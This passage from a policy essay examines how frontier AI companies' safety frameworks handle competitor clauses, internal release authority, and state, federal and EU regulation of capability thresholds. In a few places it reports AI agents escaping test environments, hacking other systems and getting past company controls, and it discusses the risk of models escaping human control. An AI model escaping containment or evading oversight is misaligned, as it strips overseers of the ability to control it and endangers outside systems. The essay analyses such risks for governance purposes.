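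Researchers could avoid part of this problem by following one domain over time. They could check whether the biological threshold became looser as biology became more profitable, without having to judge whether a cyber threshold is stricter than a biological one. Anthropic's growing business with drug companies makes such a study possible. If Anthropic loosens its biological thresholds as those sales rise, without new evidence that the danger is smaller, smaller harm will be hard to maintain as the explanation. But the benefits to patients would also be growing, and outsiders could judge whether they justified the change only if Anthropic published its estimate of them.

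## Competitor clauses and outside checks

A company can relax its requirements without changing any threshold if its framework lets it consider what rivals do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found wording of this kind in at least six of the thirteen frameworks that existed in October 2025. OpenAI's framework explicitly permits this, while Amazon's only compares its models with "existing tools", which might include other companies' models.

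### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025. The clause applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in a tracked category without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower its own safeguards in that category on three conditions:

- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
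- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's and shares information to support that claim

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause could lead to such a release, although OpenAI could not simply match the rival's safeguards. In its change log, OpenAI called the clause a clarification of its focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists. But Williams and colleagues say OpenAI's 2023 framework had no provision for comparing risk with competitors.

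OpenAI can also take rivals into account without meeting the three conditions. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including competitors' models and any public evidence of how well those companies protect them. If the group thought rivals had already made hacking help easy to get, it could accept weaker safeguards without invoking the clause. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, so outsiders might still notice.

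The clause treats every tracked category alike, but a company has the most reason to use it where safeguards drive customers to a rival. That currently applies far more to cyber and coding than to biology, so the clause could still have uneven effects.

### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

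In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in Version 3.0. GovAI explains that Anthropic also used to start from strong future safeguards and reserve the right to lower them, but now starts from weaker ones and promises to strengthen them in three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic needs to know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
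| All rivals are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
| One rival has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the rival | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

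"Highly capable" refers to Anthropic's AI research threshold, so the first two promises do not apply to a model that is dangerous only because of its hacking or biological skills. Both promises also depend on information that Anthropic concedes it will often lack. The first does not apply if Anthropic cannot tell how close its rivals are, and one careless competitor is enough to release it from the second. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to the company.

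The third promise is more useful because it applies to any model and can only raise standards. GovAI recommends that other companies copy it.

If an Anthropic risk report relies heavily on comparisons with rivals to justify going ahead, it needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It must also describe how rivals' models and safeguards compare, how the comparison affected the decision, and what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from everyone else's. OpenAI's conditions require more of the safeguards themselves, but its executives can decide that OpenAI has met them.

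### Small increases in risk can add up

The case for competitor clauses is strongest for misuse. If an attacker can get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, a company that keeps its own filters loses customers without protecting anyone. Without such a clause, more careful companies might fall behind and lose influence over how the industry develops. Companies would probably respond to their rivals anyway, so it is better for them to admit this in advance and set conditions.

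Williams and colleagues call this reasoning intuitive but think a company would struggle to show that it applies. The company would have to establish that the rival's model had crossed the threshold, that the rival's safeguards were weaker, and that weakening its own safeguards would add little risk. Anthropic could not determine whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a biological threshold, and companies know much less about each other's models. Rivals may exaggerate what their models can do and keep their safeguards secret. A company under competitive pressure could easily overestimate a rival's capabilities and underestimate its safeguards.

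Even with perfect information, the argument assumes that attackers know about the weaker model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. Williams and colleagues think the last assumption is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths.

They also doubt that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The comparison works well for accidents but poorly for misuse. An airline's precautions protect its own passengers whatever other airlines do, but an AI company's safeguards don't protect the victim of a cyberattack if the attacker uses another company's model.

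The argument for competitor clauses is weakest when the danger comes from the model itself. If one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is about 2%, and they might also help each other. A rival's carelessness is therefore no reason for a company to relax its own controls on misaligned models or automated AI research. Yet the case that commercial value has loosened thresholds currently looks strongest for AI research.

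Risk can also build up through decisions that each look reasonable. Suppose several companies agree that a 5% increase in total risk is too small to matter, and together they approve twelve such increases in two years. Total risk would rise by nearly 80% (1.05^12 ≈ 1.8), although no single decision added more than 5%. Standards could also fall suddenly if one company dropped its safeguards and the others followed.

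The law may discourage companies from using these clauses. Williams and colleagues suggest that a company that recognised a danger, guarded against it and then weakened its safeguards because of a competitor would struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. In some places, courts have held several asbestos employers liable for the same worker's illness, even though no single employer's precautions would have prevented it. Nobody has tested this argument on AI companies.

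### Who inside a company can refuse

When a competitor gives a company a reason to lower its standards, someone inside the company has to be willing and able to say no. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by the nonprofit SaferAI, checked twelve companies' frameworks for such people. Eight of the twelve scored 0% for having a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% each for mentioning a similar role. Seven of the twelve scored 0% for internal audit. Banks and nuclear operators use such roles partly to stop commercial pressure from overriding safety.

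These scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company that never mentioned its good auditors would also score zero. A high score doesn't guarantee independent checks either. Anthropic's risk officer proposes changes to its policy jointly with the chief executive, and so is not an independent check on those changes. Anthropic made its AI research threshold harder to reach three times in 2026.

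OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has even less formal power. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and can make decisions without it, and the framework notes that the group cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse the leaders' decisions, but only if it chooses to step in.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) criticises this arrangement and finds similar weaknesses elsewhere. The table combines its findings with the companies' own frameworks.

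| Company | Who decides on a release | Who could stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Trust, if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate | The board, after the decision |
| Google DeepMind | Internal bodies that it does not name | Unclear, according to the Future of Life Institute |
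| Meta | The Chief AI Officer | Nobody specified; the Future of Life Institute found no board power over releases |
| xAI | Not defined, according to the Future of Life Institute | No oversight body found |

The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so it did not assess the framework that xAI adopted at the end of that month.

It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, and its reviewers include the founder of Encode, the group whose lawyer disputed OpenAI's account of GPT-5.3-Codex. But the finding is based on published texts that anyone can compare. Companies have since said they might support a pause if several well-resourced developers in different countries stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify.

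A weaker pledge does not always lead to less cautious conduct. In 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models without waiting for its rivals, though it did so after its models had got past its controls.

In July 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which OpenAI denied. The team never had the power to block a release, but staff can influence decisions without a veto, which is why the report drew attention. If the team's experts had moved to groups with launch dates to meet, the people assessing a model's dangers could have been answering to managers who wanted to ship it. Nobody has published enough to settle which account is right.

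Employees who disagree with a decision can also report it. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports about breaches of its policy, promises not to retaliate, and gives unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees. Until July 2026 it had promised these risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, but it narrowed the group to protect sensitive information.

### What California and New York require

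California's Senate Bill 53 gives some of these promises legal force. According to Anthropic, large developers must publish a framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, give the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and protect whistleblowers. A developer that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

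According to a California Assembly analysis, the law requires companies to consider harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. That is far below the scale in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

But the law treats weapons and hacking differently. For biological and other weapons, it covers a model that gives someone expert-level help. For cyberattacks, it covers a model that acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so a criminal who directs a model through an attack step by step seems to fall outside that part of the definition. The law is looser on the more lucrative capability, which is what critics accuse the companies of. The legislators may have copied the industry's priorities, or they may have independently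 concluded that helping a weapon-maker is worse than helping a hacker.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described it as the first from a major AI company. The framework has tiers for cyberattacks and covers nuclear and radiological threats, none of which have thresholds in Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy. California's AI safety law therefore filled the most striking gap in Anthropic's voluntary policy, though in a document that gets much less attention.

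When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it wrote that the law ensures companies can't "quietly" abandon their safety commitments as competition intensifies. Two months later, it openly abandoned the commitment to pause in its voluntary policy. The law seems to have had no bearing on that decision, since Anthropic had designated the compliance framework as the document that meets its legal duties.

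OpenAI followed with its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, which contains no competitor clause and states that OpenAI will not release a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. On paper, then, a competitor's carelessness would not legally excuse such a release. But the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned a specific requirement in the Preparedness Framework that has no equivalent in the newer document, so a similar complaint today would probably have a weaker basis.

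OpenAI can also change its legal framework. It promises to show important changes to two boards and publish them, with reasons, within 30 days. This makes a secret change risky, but a company can still loosen any threshold if it is willing to explain why. GovAI notes that New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also builds on frameworks that companies write for themselves. The Act therefore has the same weakness.

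### What the European Union can do

The European Union has stronger enforcement powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

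The code of practice still lets companies define their own tiers of risk. It does not prohibit loosening a threshold, but a company that did so would have to defend its assessment to a regulator that can test the model. The code is unclear about competitors. Williams and colleagues think it allows a company to consider openly available models when deciding how well to protect its weights, but they could not tell whether the same applies to safeguards against misuse.

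The Commission has not yet shown how it will use its powers. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because both had disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Those cases would be about how the companies controlled their models, so they may not settle how strict a threshold has to be.

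### Letting someone else write the thresholds

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that transparency alone is not enough. A law that only requires a company to follow its own rules gives it a reason to write easy ones. Several proposals would take away some of the company's control over those rules.

One outside check is to license private regulators. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private firms. These firms could hire specialists and update technical rules faster than a legislature. But companies would choose their own regulator, and one with lenient thresholds would attract more clients. The government would have to detect that leniency before it could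 withdraw the licence, which requires much of the expertise it was relying on private firms to provide.

An industry body could set common thresholds instead. The Frontier Model Forum has warned that comparisons with competitors could lead to "risk creep" and suggested that companies harmonise their practices. Common rules would remove the excuse that rivals are less careful, at least among members. But the Forum's members are the companies themselves, and they might agree on a level that all their current products could meet, as the committee that set workplace chemical limits may have done for factories.

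The third option is a government agency. Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a safety case for their models and whether that case is adequate, probably through national regulation. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a law that would require developers to test for a defined set of risks, including offensive cyber operations, and answer to an agency with authority to act on the results. Anthropic would benefit from rules that also bind its competitors, but the proposal would subject it to outside judgement on cyber operations, for which its voluntary policy has no threshold.

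Three major proposals before Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, so a company could no longer clear its own product by loosening its threshold. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

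The main objection to writing thresholds into law is that nobody yet knows how to write good ones. Anthropic has argued that legislation should not lock in technical approaches "that may not make sense over time", and its own record supports this. A law that copied its March 2025 threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher would have locked in a rule that the company dropped eleven months later.

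Anthropic's decision to drop the threshold can support arguments for or against setting thresholds by law, depending on why the company dropped it. A law would have preserved a mistake if the reason was that the threshold was badly designed, but it would have prevented what critics fear if the reason was that the company's models were about to cross it. An agency that could revise thresholds after hearing the company's reasons would handle both cases better than a statute or the company alone.

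The immaturity of the science is also a weaker objection to rules about who makes decisions. In the SaferAI study, the gap between the typical company and the best practice already in use was widest for risk governance, at 55 percentage points, compared with 22 for risk analysis. The researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still developing. Legislators could therefore require a risk officer, an internal audit, and independent approval before a company loosens a threshold that its models are close to reaching, without setting the threshold themselves. These requirements would make it harder for a company to loosen a threshold so that it can release a product, but they would not correct one that was too high from the start.
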